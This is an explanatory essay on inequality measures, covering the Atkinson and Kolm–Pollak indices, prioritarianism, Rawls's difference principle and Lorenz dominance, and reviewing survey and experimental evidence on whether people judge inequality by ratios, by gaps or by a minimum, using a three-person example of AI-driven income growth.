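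The Atkinson index is the fraction of the mean that is lost in this way, *A* = 1 − *e*/*m*, where *m* is the mean. It is a relative measure, because doubling all incomes doubles both *e* and *m* and leaves *A* unchanged. With *ε* = 1, the index starts at 0.73 and stays there after proportional growth, but falls to 0.53 after growth that favours the poor and to 0.01 after the equal dividend.

Proportional growth does not change the index, but here it raises the equally distributed equivalent income from $10,000 to $100,000. The table shows this income, in thousands of dollars, for several levels of inequality aversion.

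| Inequality aversion (*ε*) | Start | Proportional growth | Growth that favours the poor | Equal dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 37 | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 223 | 270 | 369 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 174 | 367 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 27 | 76 | 365 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 13 | 39 | 359 |
| No limit (the lowest income) | 1 | 10 | 30 | 334 |

Higher aversion keeps the four cases in the same order but greatly changes the gaps between them. The gaps matter if equality reduces the total. If sharing everything equally slowed growth enough to halve the total, each person would have $185,000. With an aversion of 1, that would still be slightly better than growth that favours the poor, which is worth $174,000 each. It would be much worse with an aversion of 0.5, because growth that favours the poor is then worth $270,000 each.

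### Rawls's difference principle

As aversion rises without limit, the score comes to depend only on the lowest income. This resembles John Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Parfit describes Rawls's principle as close to an extreme version of the priority view, with some important limits. Rawls applies it to a society's basic institutions, alongside equal liberties and equality of opportunity, and considers how a typical member of the worst-off group fares instead of the single poorest person.

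In the three-person example, the principle supports the equal dividend, which gives the poorest person $334,000. But it would also rank incomes of $31,000 for everybody above incomes of $30,000, $200,000 and $880,000, giving up more than a million dollars a year in total so that the poorest person can have another $1,000. For the Atkinson formula to produce the same ranking, inequality aversion would have to be about 35.

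Parfit thinks absolute priority for the worst off is hard to defend without a concern for equality, because it is unclear why the smallest benefit to them should outweigh any benefit to others. It makes more sense if equal shares are the starting point, because the worst off can then veto any departure from equality that leaves them with less than another arrangement would. So the principle probably needs an egalitarian argument, even though it ranks distributions only by how well off the worst off are.

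### An absolute version

The Atkinson index has an absolute counterpart, the Kolm–Pollak index, which uses *g*(*x*) = −exp(−*κx*). The equally distributed equivalent income is then:

*e* = −(1/*κ*) ln((1/*n*) Σ exp(−*κx*ᵢ))

The index is *m* − *e*, the amount of money per person lost to inequality. If everyone receives the same sum, *m* and *e* both rise by that sum, so the index stays the same.

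The number *κ* sets how quickly the weight of a dollar falls as income rises, and its size depends on the unit of money. If *κ* is 0.01 with incomes in thousands of dollars, a dollar for one person counts about 2.7 times as much as a dollar for someone whose income is $100,000 a year higher, at any income level.

| Thousand dollars, *κ* = 0.01 | Mean | Equally distributed equivalent | Kolm–Pollak index |
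|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37 | 28 | 9 |
| Proportional growth | 370 | 86 | 284 |
| Growth that favours the poor | 370 | 123 | 247 |
| Equal dividend | 370 | 361 | 9 |

The index rises steeply after proportional growth, as the absolute Gini does, but the equally distributed equivalent income triples. A prioritarian can therefore welcome the growth while accepting that it has increased absolute inequality. The choice between measuring inequality by ratios or by gaps matters much less when the aim is to raise the equivalent income rather than lower the index.

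The same dispute arises in choosing *g*. Under Atkinson with an aversion of 1, a dollar for the poorest person counts 100 times as much as a dollar for the richest, both before and after proportional growth. Under this version of Kolm–Pollak, it counts 2.7 times as much before the growth and about 20,000 times as much after. If *κ* stays the same while an economy grows many times over, the absolute version gets closer to counting only gains to the poorest. That is a good reason to prefer Atkinson's formula for very large gains.

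### What all prioritarians agree on

Comparing two distributions doesn't always require choosing a formula. If incomes are added up from the poorest person to the richest, and one distribution's running total is at least as high as the other's at every point and higher somewhere, economists say that it has generalised Lorenz dominance. An ordinary Lorenz curve shows shares of income, but this comparison uses amounts, so it takes account of growth as well as inequality.

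| Running total (thousand dollars) | Poorest | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 11 | 111 |
| Proportional growth | 10 | 110 | 1,110 |
| Growth that favours the poor | 30 | 230 | 1,110 |
| Equal dividend | 334 | 677 | 1,110 |

Each number in the table is at least as high as the one above it. Every prioritarian therefore ranks the four cases in the same order, with the equal dividend best, as long as money affects everyone's wellbeing in the same way and an extra dollar never does a richer person more good than a poorer one.

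All prioritarians approve of gains for everybody and of transfers from richer to poorer, and each step from the starting distribution to the equal dividend is one or the other. Proportional growth makes everyone better off than at the start. Compared with that, growth that favours the poor moves $20,000 from the richest person to the poorest and $100,000 from the richest to the middle person. The equal dividend moves a further $304,000 from the richest to the poorest and $143,000 from the richest to the middle person.

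The test also settles the earlier choice between fivefold proportional growth and tenfold growth that favours the poor, for which the Gini and the absolute Gini gave different rankings. The running totals are 5, 55 and 555 under the fivefold growth and 30, 230 and 1,110 under the tenfold growth. The tenfold totals are higher at every step, so every prioritarian prefers the tenfold growth.

Sometimes the running totals cross, as they do for growth that favours the poor and the variant described earlier, in which incomes are $20,000, $250,000 and $840,000. Under Atkinson's formula, the variant is better if inequality aversion is below about 0.49 and worse if it is higher. Prioritarians must then say how much priority they give to the worse off.

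### One person's risks and conflicts between people

Prioritarians give extra weight to bad outcomes even when only one person is involved. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) based an influential objection on this in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In their later version, a parent has two children, Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who will soon be disabled. If the family moved to the city, Ann's well-being would be 60 and Ben's 39. If it moved to a suburb, they would be 70 and 30. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of the children's well-being would choose the city, because √60 + √39 is 13.99 and √70 + √30 is 13.84.

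Suppose there is only one child, Cathy, with an even chance of ending up healthy like Ann or disabled like Ben. Her expected wellbeing is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb. On the measure of wellbeing that Otsuka and Voorhoeve use, anyone thinking only of Cathy would choose the suburb. But if prioritarians take the square root of her wellbeing in each possible outcome, they choose the city again, because the sums are the same as before.

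The objection is that this kind of prioritarian may go against the expected interests of the only person affected, and also treats a risk within one life like a conflict between two people. Cathy's possible loss can be compensated by a possible gain of her own, whereas Ben gains nothing from Ann's good fortune. Egalitarians avoid this problem because there is nobody for Cathy to be unequal to.

Some prioritarians reply that their view applies only to conflicts between people, and so not to Cathy. Others accept the result and argue that it is more urgent to help her in the future where she is disabled. *Prioritarianism*, a 2019 paper defending the view, argues that a person's autonomy matters when a choice affects only them, so a prioritarian who also values autonomy can treat Cathy's case differently from a conflict between people.

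Another option is to work out each person's expected wellbeing first and then apply *g*. This gives the right answer for Cathy but creates a new problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people ends up at 80 and which at 20. Each has an expected wellbeing of 50, so this version ranks the toss equal to a guarantee of 50 for both. But prioritarians think 50 for both is better than 80 and 20, and the toss is certain to produce 80 and 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that egalitarians face a similar conflict between expected interests and final results when more than one person is involved.

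The reply that limits priority to conflicts between people seems the best of these, because it keeps the view's appeal in Nagel's example. The objection does little to weaken the rankings in the three-person example, where the incomes are certain and belong to different people.

### How much priority?

The priority view doesn't include an exchange rate between benefits to the worse off and benefits to the better off. Parfit says people have to use their judgement. Economists have tried to measure that judgement by asking people about a leaky bucket, which carries money from a richer person to a poorer one but loses some of it on the way. The more leakage someone accepts, the higher their inequality aversion. Under Atkinson's formula, a small transfer is worthwhile if more than (*x*ₚ/*x*ᵣ)^*ε* of each dollar arrives, where *x*ₚ is the poorer person's income, *x*ᵣ is the richer person's, and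 *ε* is the level of inequality aversion.

| Inequality aversion (*ε*) | Least that must arrive from each dollar if the giver is twice as rich | If the giver is ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 cents | 32 cents |
| 1 | 50 cents | 10 cents |
| 2 | 25 cents | 1 cent |

In *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999) put questions of this kind to students in Australia and Israel. The students were substantially less averse to inequality than economists typically assume when they measure inequality or design taxes. A formula based on the Gini also generally fitted their answers better than Atkinson's formula or its absolute counterpart.

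The Gini-based formula sets the equally distributed equivalent income at the mean minus the absolute Gini, which comes to $15,000 at the start of the three-person example. It gives the poorest of three people five times the weight of the richest, however far apart their incomes are. If the students thought this way, they weren't prioritarians, because the weight they gave a person depended on that person's rank among the others.

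These answers are weak evidence about how much priority is right. Students are not typical of the public, and someone who rejects a leaky transfer may just dislike waste. Philosophers' examples suggest much higher figures. If we apply Atkinson's formula to wellbeing, preferring a level of 140 for everyone in the Divided World requires an aversion of at least 1.2, and choosing the city for Nagel's children, using Parfit's figures, requires about 1.9. The comparison is rough because the students were dividing money and Parfit's numbers are illustrative.

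Another way to choose a level of aversion is to look at which changes would count as improvements under it. Suppose AI raises the richest person's income from $100,000 to $1 million and cuts the poorest person's from $1,000 to $500, while the middle person stays at $10,000. With an aversion of 1, the equally distributed equivalent income rises from $10,000 to about $17,000. With an aversion of 2, it falls from about $2,700 to $1,400. The change counts as an improvement for any aversion below about 1.2. Anyone who thinks that a rich person's extra $900,000 cannot make up for halving an income of less than three dollars a day should therefore use an aversion above that level.

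## Do people judge inequality by ratios, by gaps or by a minimum?

Philosophers and economists defend their preferred measures with examples and expect most people to share their reactions. Since the 1980s researchers have tested such reactions by showing people short lists of incomes and asking which is more unequal, and the answers have not come close to general agreement on any measure.

### Doubling every income or adding the same sum

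Amiel and Cowell (1999) describe the best-known of these tests in *Thinking About Inequality*. They questioned 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. One question compared incomes of 5, 8 and 10 with incomes twice as high (10, 16 and 20). Another compared 5, 8 and 10 with 10, 13 and 15, which gives everyone 5 more.

Of the students, 37% said that doubling leaves inequality unchanged and that adding 5 reduces it, as someone who judges by ratios should (scale invariance). Another 17% said that doubling raises inequality and that adding 5 leaves it unchanged, as someone who judges by gaps should (translation invariance). A further 15% took the intermediate view that doubling raises inequality and adding 5 lowers it. The other 31% gave combinations that fit none of these views, including 9% who said that neither change made a difference.

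*Absolute or relative* (Barletta, Ferreira and Salvucci, 2023) describes two similar studies from the 1990s. Ballano and Ruiz-Castillo questioned Spanish students, economics professors and trade union employees, while Harrison and Seidl questioned more than 1,700 students at five German universities. Barletta and colleagues then asked 1,193 young adults in Mozambique the same kind of questions. Jancewicz's *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined* repeated Amiel and Cowell's questionnaire with 132 students in Poland.

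| Study | Accepted scale invariance (ratios) | Accepted translation invariance (gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Amiel and Cowell, four countries | 37% | 17% |
| Ballano and Ruiz-Castillo, Spain | 30% | 19% |
| Harrison and Seidl, Germany | 39% | 31% |
| Jancewicz, Poland | 16% | 26% |
| Barletta and colleagues, Mozambique | 11% | 4% |

More respondents judge inequality by ratios than by gaps everywhere except Poland, but neither group is a majority anywhere. Jancewicz suspects that a statistics course influenced the Polish students, because they had probably learned about variance, which stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same amount.

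Martin Ravallion surveyed his students at Georgetown University before his course reached the measurement of inequality. He asked them, for example, whether incomes of 2, 4 and 6 are more unequal than incomes of 1, 2 and 3. The richest person has three times as much as the poorest in both cases, but the gap between them is 4 in the first and 2 in the second. On his website, Economics and Poverty, he reports that 270 of 320 students answered, and that half of them were relativists, who judge inequality by ratios, and half were absolutists, who judge it by gaps.

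Asking whether doubling every income raises inequality isn't enough to identify people who judge by gaps, because people with a view between ratios and gaps also say yes. In Amiel and Cowell's study, 35% of students said yes, but only about half of those also said that adding the same sum to every income leaves inequality unchanged.

The rule people accept may also depend on how rich the people in the example are, according to evidence in *Income Transformation and Income Inequality* (Amiel and Cowell, 1997). Someone who applies one rule to the three-person example at the start might therefore apply another after incomes rise tenfold.

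### Young adults in Mozambique

The Mozambican respondents were between 15 and 33 years old and lived in the cities of Beira and Maputo. Only 9% had any education beyond secondary school, whereas most earlier studies surveyed students. Barletta and colleagues asked them which of two villages, each with two households, was more equal. The households in Village A always had incomes of 1,000 and 10,000 meticais, a ratio of 10 and a gap of 9,000.

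| Incomes in village B | Ratio in B | Gap in B | "A is more equal" | "B is more equal" | "The same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 20,000 | 10 | 18,000 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| 3,000 and 12,000 | 4 | 9,000 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| 5,000 and 30,000 | 6 | 25,000 | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| 5,000 and 12,000 | 2.4 | 7,000 | 16% | 73% | 11% |

In the first comparison, where incomes are twice as high in village B, 39% gave the answer consistent with judging inequality by gaps and 19% the answer consistent with ratios. In the second, where each household in B has 2,000 more, 11% gave the answer consistent with gaps and 70% the answer consistent with ratios. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could have concluded that Mozambicans judge inequality by gaps or by ratios, depending on the question.

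Few people were consistent across both questions. About 11% gave the ratio answer twice and 4% gave the gap answer twice, while 25% took the intermediate view. The most common combination, from 34% of respondents, was to call village B more equal both times, which implies that doubling incomes and adding a fixed sum both reduce inequality. This share rose to 38% when Barletta and colleagues added a third household to each village.

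No standard measure of inequality falls when every income doubles. Barletta and colleagues suggest that these respondents may treat any rise in income as a fall in inequality, though the survey could not test this. Amiel and Cowell's questionnaire contains a possible reason. One answer to its verbal question about doubling incomes was that inequality falls because more people can then afford their basic needs. Only 12% of their students and 15% of Jancewicz's chose this answer, but it may appeal more to people who live among the poor. If so, some people who seem confused about ratios and gaps are judging inequality by a minimum.

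Village B was the most popular answer in all four comparisons, possibly because it was always the richer village or because the interviewer always mentioned it second. Some respondents may have been choosing the village where they would prefer to live.

The third comparison most resembles the growth that favours the poor in the three-person example, because village B has a lower ratio but a much wider gap. In this comparison, 52% sided with ratios and 42% with gaps. Some of the 52% probably chose B only because it was richer, so the two views may have had about equal support.

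The fourth comparison works as a test of understanding because Village B has both a smaller ratio and a smaller gap, so it is more equal by either type of measure. Yet 27% of respondents disagreed. If they were guessing at random among the three answers, about a third of all guessers would have chosen correctly by chance, so as many as two-fifths of the sample could have been guessing. Differences of a few percentage points in this survey therefore mean little.

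### Do most people think in gaps?

In his Resilience essay, Hickel calls the absolute view of inequality the common-sense one, citing a small poll he ran. He asked close to 200 people what they think economists mean when they say that inequality is increasing or decreasing, and let them answer in their own words. He reports that about 95% described absolute gaps.

The poll is weak evidence. Hickel does not explain how he found the respondents or sorted their answers. "The gap between rich and poor" is an everyday phrase for inequality of any kind, so someone who writes that the gap is closing could mean in dollars or in percentages. He also asked respondents about the meaning of a word without showing them a case in which the ratio falls while the gap grows.

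The questionnaires support part of Hickel's claim. Many people think inequality rises when all incomes grow by the same percentage, including 35% of Amiel and Cowell's students, 39% of the Mozambicans and about half of Ravallion's students. Economists who report only the Gini coefficient leave out this view.

But someone who consistently judges inequality by absolute gaps must also think that it stays the same when everyone receives the same sum. Only 31% of Amiel and Cowell's students and 11% of the Mozambicans said this, although 52% of the Polish students did. Most people outside Poland would probably say that the equal dividend makes the three people in the example more equal. So they judge by gaps more often when incomes grow proportionally than when everyone receives an equal payment, which fits an intermediate measure better than an absolute one.

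People who care about gaps may also fail to foresee how much growth will widen them. Kaiser (2023), in *Growth and Inequality*, divided online participants into groups of seven, with starting incomes of $1, $4 or $7. Every income grew by 25% a round for 30 rounds, to $808, $3,231 or $5,655. The gap between the richest and the poorest grew from $6 to $4,847, while the ratio stayed at 7. Kaiser paid participants for accurate forecasts of the final incomes. They underestimated how much the gap would grow, but were much better at predicting that the ratio would not change. In a fast-growing economy, people may therefore accept a distribution plan and later be surprised by the gaps it produces.

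### Why people contradict themselves

Jancewicz interviewed ten of the Polish students, nearly all of whom had given several inconsistent answers. Some had used "the same" to mean "I don't know", and others had picked an answer at random when they were unsure. Many had not noticed that their answers conflicted, because the questions about doubling and about adding a fixed sum were separate.

About a quarter of the Polish students (24%) said that neither change affects inequality. Jancewicz showed the interviewees who gave this answer all three lists together (5, 8, 10; 10, 16, 20; and 10, 13, 15). Most of them then said the lists differed in inequality, because the last two have the same lowest income but 10, 16, 20 is plainly more spread out. Their first answers reflected what they noticed in each pair of lists rather than a settled principle.

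Other contradictions had reasons behind them. Adding a sum to every income and taking it away again are opposite changes, so anyone who thinks one leaves inequality unchanged should think the same of the other. Yet 19% of students in both studies gave conflicting answers to these questions. One interviewee said that logically inequality should stay the same when everybody loses the same amount, but that it would feel higher once people had to "count every penny". This student, too, seems to have been thinking about a minimum.

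Some interviewees also multiplied the incomes in their heads. Amiel and Cowell had named no currency, so that students in different countries would see the same problem, but some of the Poles read an income of 1 as 1 zloty and others read it as 1,000 zlotys. Some of those who multiplied the incomes had also said that multiplying incomes changes inequality, so they were answering a different question from the one asked.

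The students' answers also depended on whether a question used words or numbers. When the questionnaire described a doubling of incomes in words, 45% of the Polish students said that inequality stays the same. But only eight of the 132 gave the ratio answer to every question on the subject, verbal or numerical, and only ten always gave the gap answer.

Even the transfer principle, which nearly all economists accept, gets weak support in these tests. When the question was put in words, 60% of Amiel and Cowell's students agreed that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality. When it was put in numbers, only 35% agreed that incomes of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13 are more equal than incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. Many of Jancewicz's interviewees had not noticed a transfer. They saw that the incomes were no longer evenly spaced and that the poorest person had fallen further behind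 the next poorest.

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, tested this principle on 1,028 adults chosen to represent the French population. In a 2021 online experiment, each person compared 44 pairs of lists of five incomes. In just 38% of answers, participants said that a transfer from richer to poorer had reduced inequality. The share was 45% when the richest person gave to the poorest and 32% when neither of them took part.

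These low figures only partly reflect confusion. Four of the 44 questions asked whether completely equal incomes were more equal than unequal ones, and only 44% of people got all four right. Among those who did, agreement that a transfer makes society more equal rose to 67% for transfers from the richest to the poorest but stayed below 40% for transfers between two middling incomes.

Aymeric and Magdalou also worked out how much weight each of these more careful respondents gave to incomes at different ranks. The weights varied widely between individuals, but the median weights were almost exactly those of the Gini. This is a point in favour of the Gini as a compromise between people who disagree. The result doesn't help us choose between the Gini and the absolute Gini, though, because both lists in every pair had the same total, and the two measures always agree when the totals are equal.

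### Poverty as a matter of degree

Sterck (2025), in *How Many Days to Get a Dollar?*, found that most of the people he surveyed do not draw a sharp line between the poor and everyone else. Such a line might be expected if many people care about a minimum. He surveyed 2,268 people in Kenya, India, South Africa and the United States, along with about 250 academics and policymakers invited to his talks. He told most of them that nobody can meet their basic needs on less than $2.50 a day.

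One question compared someone on $0.50 a day with someone on $1.50. About a quarter of respondents said the two were equally poor, which is how they count in a poverty headcount. About half said the first person was three times poorer, which is the ratio of the incomes. Ratio answers were still the most common type when the incomes were $1 and $3, even though the second person was then above the poverty line. Overall, Sterck classes about a third of respondents as thinking in terms of a poverty line and about half as treating poverty as a matter of degree.

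The wording may have biased the answers toward ratios. The possible answers included "2 times poorer", "3 times poorer" and "4 times poorer", which could prompt people to divide one income by the other. Someone could also compare two people's poverty by ratios and still judge a society's inequality by gaps.

Sterck's questions about giving money away are more informative. Respondents could raise the income of someone on $1 a day or someone on $2 a day, and more than 70% chose the poorer person. They did so even when the same sum would have lifted the other person over the poverty line, which would have been the better choice if the aim were to reduce the number of people in poverty.

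Sterck then varied the sums to estimate inequality aversion, which averaged 2.4 for the public and 2.1 for the experts. Earlier leaky-bucket studies typically produced values below 0.5. Sterck thinks those values also reflected dislike of taxes, of wasteful government and of taking money from people, so he asked only who should gain. His estimates are probably better for a fund that hands out new money, but they come from choices between very poor people. People might show less aversion when choosing between someone with a middling income and someone with a high one.

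He proposes measuring poverty by the average time people need to get one dollar, which ranks outcomes the same way as Atkinson's formula with an aversion of 2. In the three-person example, this time is 3.2 hours at the start. Proportional growth cuts it to 19 minutes, growth that favours the poor cuts it to 7 minutes, and the equal dividend cuts it to less than a minute and a half. The World Bank has adopted a version of the measure to monitor shared prosperity.

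### Groups that had to agree on a rule

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people to choose a rule for distributing income instead of judging lists. In the experiments behind their book *Choosing Justice* (1992), small groups of students discussed several rules and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then assigned each student an income class at random and paid them accordingly, so nobody knew while choosing whether they would end up rich or poor. The groups considered four main rules:

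- make the lowest income as high as possible, which resembles Rawls's difference principle
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible, but guarantee everyone a minimum
- make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

A large majority of groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose the rule that resembles Rawls's. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) repeated the experiment with Polish students, and the guaranteed minimum was again the most popular choice. Later work has found more support for Rawls. In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach and colleagues (2003) asked American students to judge different income distributions, and a considerable minority gave answers that fit his principle.

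The rules lead to different choices when sharing equally reduces the total. Suppose the three people in the example could have proportional growth, growth that favours the poor, or equal shares of a total half as large, which would give them $185,000 each. A group that wanted the highest average with a minimum of $20,000 would choose growth that favours the poor. A group that wanted the highest possible minimum would choose equal shares, and so would a group that limited the gap to $500,000. But if the first group raised its minimum to $50,000, it would have to choose equal shares too. People who agree to seek the highest average with a minimum therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved until they also agree on the amount of that minimum.

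The limit on the gap is an absolute measure, and few groups chose it when they could choose a minimum instead. Participants couldn't choose a limit on a ratio or a top share, so the experiment can't show whether relative measures would have been more popular. Groups may also have chosen the minimum more for insurance than for justice. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a selfish reason to want a guarantee, and a group that must be unanimous has a reason to compromise between raising the average income and raising the lowest. People who already know they own shares in an AI company might choose differently.

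### Fairness or equality

The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argue in *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017) that people are troubled by unfairness, which often comes with inequality, rather than by inequality itself. In one experiment they discuss, children dividing an odd number of erasers between two boys who had done the same work preferred to throw the last one away. When one boy had worked harder, they gave him the extra eraser. Adults asked to describe an ideal distribution of wealth also choose an unequal one. In an American survey by Michael Norton and Dan Ariely, the richest fifth in the average respondent's ideal society own about three times as much as the poorest fifth.

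This last result shows that people don't want complete equality, which few egalitarians propose. They may still care how much inequality there is, since the ideal society in that survey is far more equal than the United States. Someone can think it fair to reward effort but unfair for one person to have a fortune thousands of times larger than other people's.

What people judge to be fair can also depend on how much inequality they are used to. Kaiser cites research suggesting that people adopt whichever fairness principle suits their own interests, or come to believe that rewards are deserved because they want to see the world as just. If rising inequality makes people think that larger differences are fair, their acceptance of it is weak evidence that it is fair.

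Surveys support the view that people care about fairness in general. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), reviews evidence mostly from the United States and other Western countries. It finds that both rich and poor people give considerable weight to whether the poor deserve help, and that people generally prefer redistributing opportunities at the start of life to redistributing final incomes. Large minorities still hold egalitarian or libertarian views. Beliefs about who deserves help also vary between places. In Mozambique, 78% of Barletta and colleagues' respondents blamed poverty on circumstances outside people's control, and 22% blamed laziness.

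If most people judge by fairness, their verdict on the three-person example depends on where the new 999 thousand dollars came from. People who regard AI profits as luck have no reason to favour the richest person, just as the children who threw away an eraser had no reason to favour either boy, so they may see the equal dividend as the fair division. People who think the richest person earned the money by building the AI could accept growth that favours the poor, or even proportional growth, without any view on ratios or gaps.

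## Does the statistic chosen change how much redistribution people want?

Before taxes, American incomes have a Gini coefficient of 0.59, and the top 10% of earners receive 47% of the total. Both figures describe the same incomes, so it seems people should want the same amount of redistribution whichever one they read. In *The Metric is the Message*, Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026) tested whether the choice of statistic changes how much redistribution people want.

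The study recruited 1,246 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and taught them to read a chart of a country's incomes. Everyone then saw the same charts for the United States, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and two invented countries. One group saw only the charts. Each of the other four groups also saw one statistic in the corner of every chart: the Gini, the top 10%'s share, the bottom 40%'s share, or the Palma ratio, which is the top 10%'s share divided by the bottom 40%'s.

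For each country, participants rated how unequal and how fair the distribution was, then chose a tax rate between 0 and 100%. The tax would apply to ten workers doing a small task. Their pay would be as unequal as incomes in that country, with £100 for the best performer, and they would share the tax money equally. The researchers promised to carry out one participant's choice, picked at random. The choice picked was a 20% tax on American workers, which raised the lowest pay from £1.40 to about £5 and cut the highest to £84.

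| Statistic shown with the chart | Figure for the US | Average tax chosen for the US | Average tax, all six countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.5% | 42.5% |
| Gini | 0.59 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| Palma ratio | 5.51 | 47.3% | 43.7% |
| Top 10% share | 46.8% | 48.7% | 46.6% |
| Bottom 40% share | 8.5% | 49.6% | 46.1% |

People who saw the top 10%'s share chose taxes 4.6 percentage points higher than people who saw the Gini. The difference fell to 3.5 points after Siniakova and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and political views. They calculate that the Gini of the underlying incomes would have to rise by 0.12 to 0.17 to have the same effect, roughly the gap between the Netherlands and Argentina.

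That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people's tax choices didn't depend much on inequality. The group with no statistic chose an average tax of 34% for an invented country with almost equal incomes and 47% for South Africa, one of the world's most unequal countries.

### How firm is the result?

The researchers had planned to compare the three statistics about particular groups (the two shares and the Palma ratio) with the Gini and the plain chart. Taxes were 3.2 points higher with the three statistics than with the other two. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty.

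The effects of single statistics are less certain. Given the size of the groups, the true difference between the effects of the top share and the Gini could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nine points. Compared with the plain chart, the top share raised taxes by about four points, but the increase was statistically significant only after the adjustment. The bottom share had a slightly smaller and less certain effect, and the Gini had no clear effect on taxes.

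The Palma ratio had no clear effect on taxes, fairness ratings or perceived inequality. This may be partly because of the invented countries. In the four real countries, people who saw the Palma ratio chose taxes about three points higher than people who saw only the chart, but in both invented countries they chose lower taxes. One invented country also had a listed Gini of 0.83, although its listed income shares were incompatible with a Gini much above 0.5. Participants therefore saw the highest Gini of the six countries alongside a Palma ratio of 2.93, only about half the American one.

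The evidence is firmer that the choice of statistic affected how unequal people thought the countries were. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings were 0.45 points lower with the Gini than with the chart alone, and 0.26 points higher with the top share. People who saw the Gini also reported feeling less sad and happier. The experiment can't show why. A Gini of 0.59 may look small next to a top share of 46.8%. Researchers could test this by showing the Gini on a scale from 0 to 100.

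Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. Almost a third of the people who saw a statistic could not say whether a redistributive tax would raise or lower it, but the effects on them did not differ consistently from the effects on the rest.

### Experts and newspapers

Siniakova and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 255 academics and policy staff, comparing only the Gini and the top share. Experts who saw the Gini rated the countries half a point less unequal than experts who saw the top share did, so expertise does not remove the effect. The two groups gave similar fairness ratings and chose similar taxes, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect on taxes as large as the one found among the public.

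The experts also predicted how the public would respond. They correctly expected people to favor higher taxes with the top share than with the Gini, but predicted a difference about three times as large as the actual one. An expert who wants more redistribution therefore has a reason to publicize top shares, though a weaker one than most experts believe.

Newspapers differ in which statistics they print. The researchers counted articles about inequality in 39 newspapers and news magazines from eight Western countries. Within a country, publications with more left-wing readers mentioned top shares more often relative to the Gini. That ratio would be about five times as high for the most left-leaning paper as for the most right-leaning one. Editors may be trying to influence readers, citing the researchers they trust, or giving readers what they expect.

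The counts are rough because the search used the American spelling "percent" and so missed many British articles. Searching the *Guardian* for the British spelling found about five times as many articles. The choice of spelling affects the comparison between left and right only if it distorted the counts for left-wing and right-wing British papers differently.

### Amounts, percentages and multiples

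The American experiment used four relative measures, so it can't show whether people respond differently to gaps in money. Oppel (2023), in *Communication matters*, came closer to testing this with 2,044 South African adults. Participants rated the fairness of three imaginary distributions, with Ginis of 32.8, 46.8 and 60.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. They read how much the poorest, the middle and the richest person held in each one. Two groups saw these holdings as amounts, in either small or large numbers of units. A third group saw percentages of the total, and a fourth saw multiples, such as "1900 times as much".

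Participants also rated fairness from 0 to 100. From the least to the most unequal distribution, ratings fell by 11 and 13 points in the two groups that read amounts, but by only 2 points among those who read percentages and 1 point among those who read multiples.

A safer conclusion from this is that people notice a change in inequality more easily when they see amounts, rather than that they object to gaps more than to ratios. Anyone who reads two amounts can work out both the gap and the ratio. The descriptions also didn't match. In the least unequal distribution, the richest person had 10,000 times as much as the poorest in small units but less than eight times as much in large units. The percentages and multiples may also have confused people. Nearly four in ten of those who read them rated the most unequal distribution as fairer than the least unequal one, compared with about a quarter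 of those who read amounts.

### Gaps that people do not see coming

People's views about redistribution may also depend on how much inequality they expect in the future. In the experiment by Kaiser described earlier, where every income grew by 25% a round, participants' forecasts implied a standard deviation that averaged about two-fifths of the true one. Psychologists call such underestimates exponential growth bias. Each year's growth builds on the last, but people tend to imagine growth as adding similar amounts each year.

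In a second experiment, the lowest incomes grew by 24% a round and the highest by 27%. Over 30 rounds, this difference doubled the ratio of the highest incomes to the lowest, from 7 to 14. Participants underestimated this rise in relative inequality too.

Kaiser expected people who underestimated inequality to vote for lower taxes. To test this, he showed some participants in the first experiment how each tax rate would change the incomes they had forecast, and showed others how it would change the true incomes. Among people with middle or high incomes, those who saw their own forecasts voted for an average tax rate of 48%, and those who saw the true figures voted for 41%, the opposite of what he expected.

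The difference came from people with middle incomes who misjudged what the tax would cost them. Some forecast so poorly that they expected to gain from redistribution or lose almost nothing. After accounting for these mistakes, Kaiser found no sign that the size of the gaps affected the tax rate people chose. In a third experiment, which involved no forecasts, personal cost again mattered and the level of inequality did not.

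But a given tax rate takes more money when incomes are higher. Participants who understood that redistribution would cost them were willing to give up more money when they saw the true, larger gaps. They may therefore have cared about the gaps, even though they chose the same tax rate.

### Incomes at the very top

People seem to be especially bad at judging the incomes of the very richest. In *Selective insensitivity to income held by the richest*, Szaszi, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) asked Americans how much a household in their county needed to earn to be in various income groups. Respondents gave figures that were much too low for the top 1%, but they did not underestimate the figures for lower groups in the same way. A second study found the same pattern when participants could win money for accurate answers.

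Lack of information does not fully explain the mistake. In another experiment, participants clicked through the incomes of 100 imaginary people one at a time. Giving the richest person between 35% and 50% of all income raised the average income of the top fifth by about $254,000, but participants' estimates typically rose by only $50,000. When the extra income went to the next nine richest people instead, participants did not underestimate the increase. So people may be less likely to notice gains from AI if the gains go to a few owners than if they are spread across the top tenth.

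Not all the evidence agrees. Szaszi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people overestimated the income needed to be in the top 1%, though that study had them choose between two answers.

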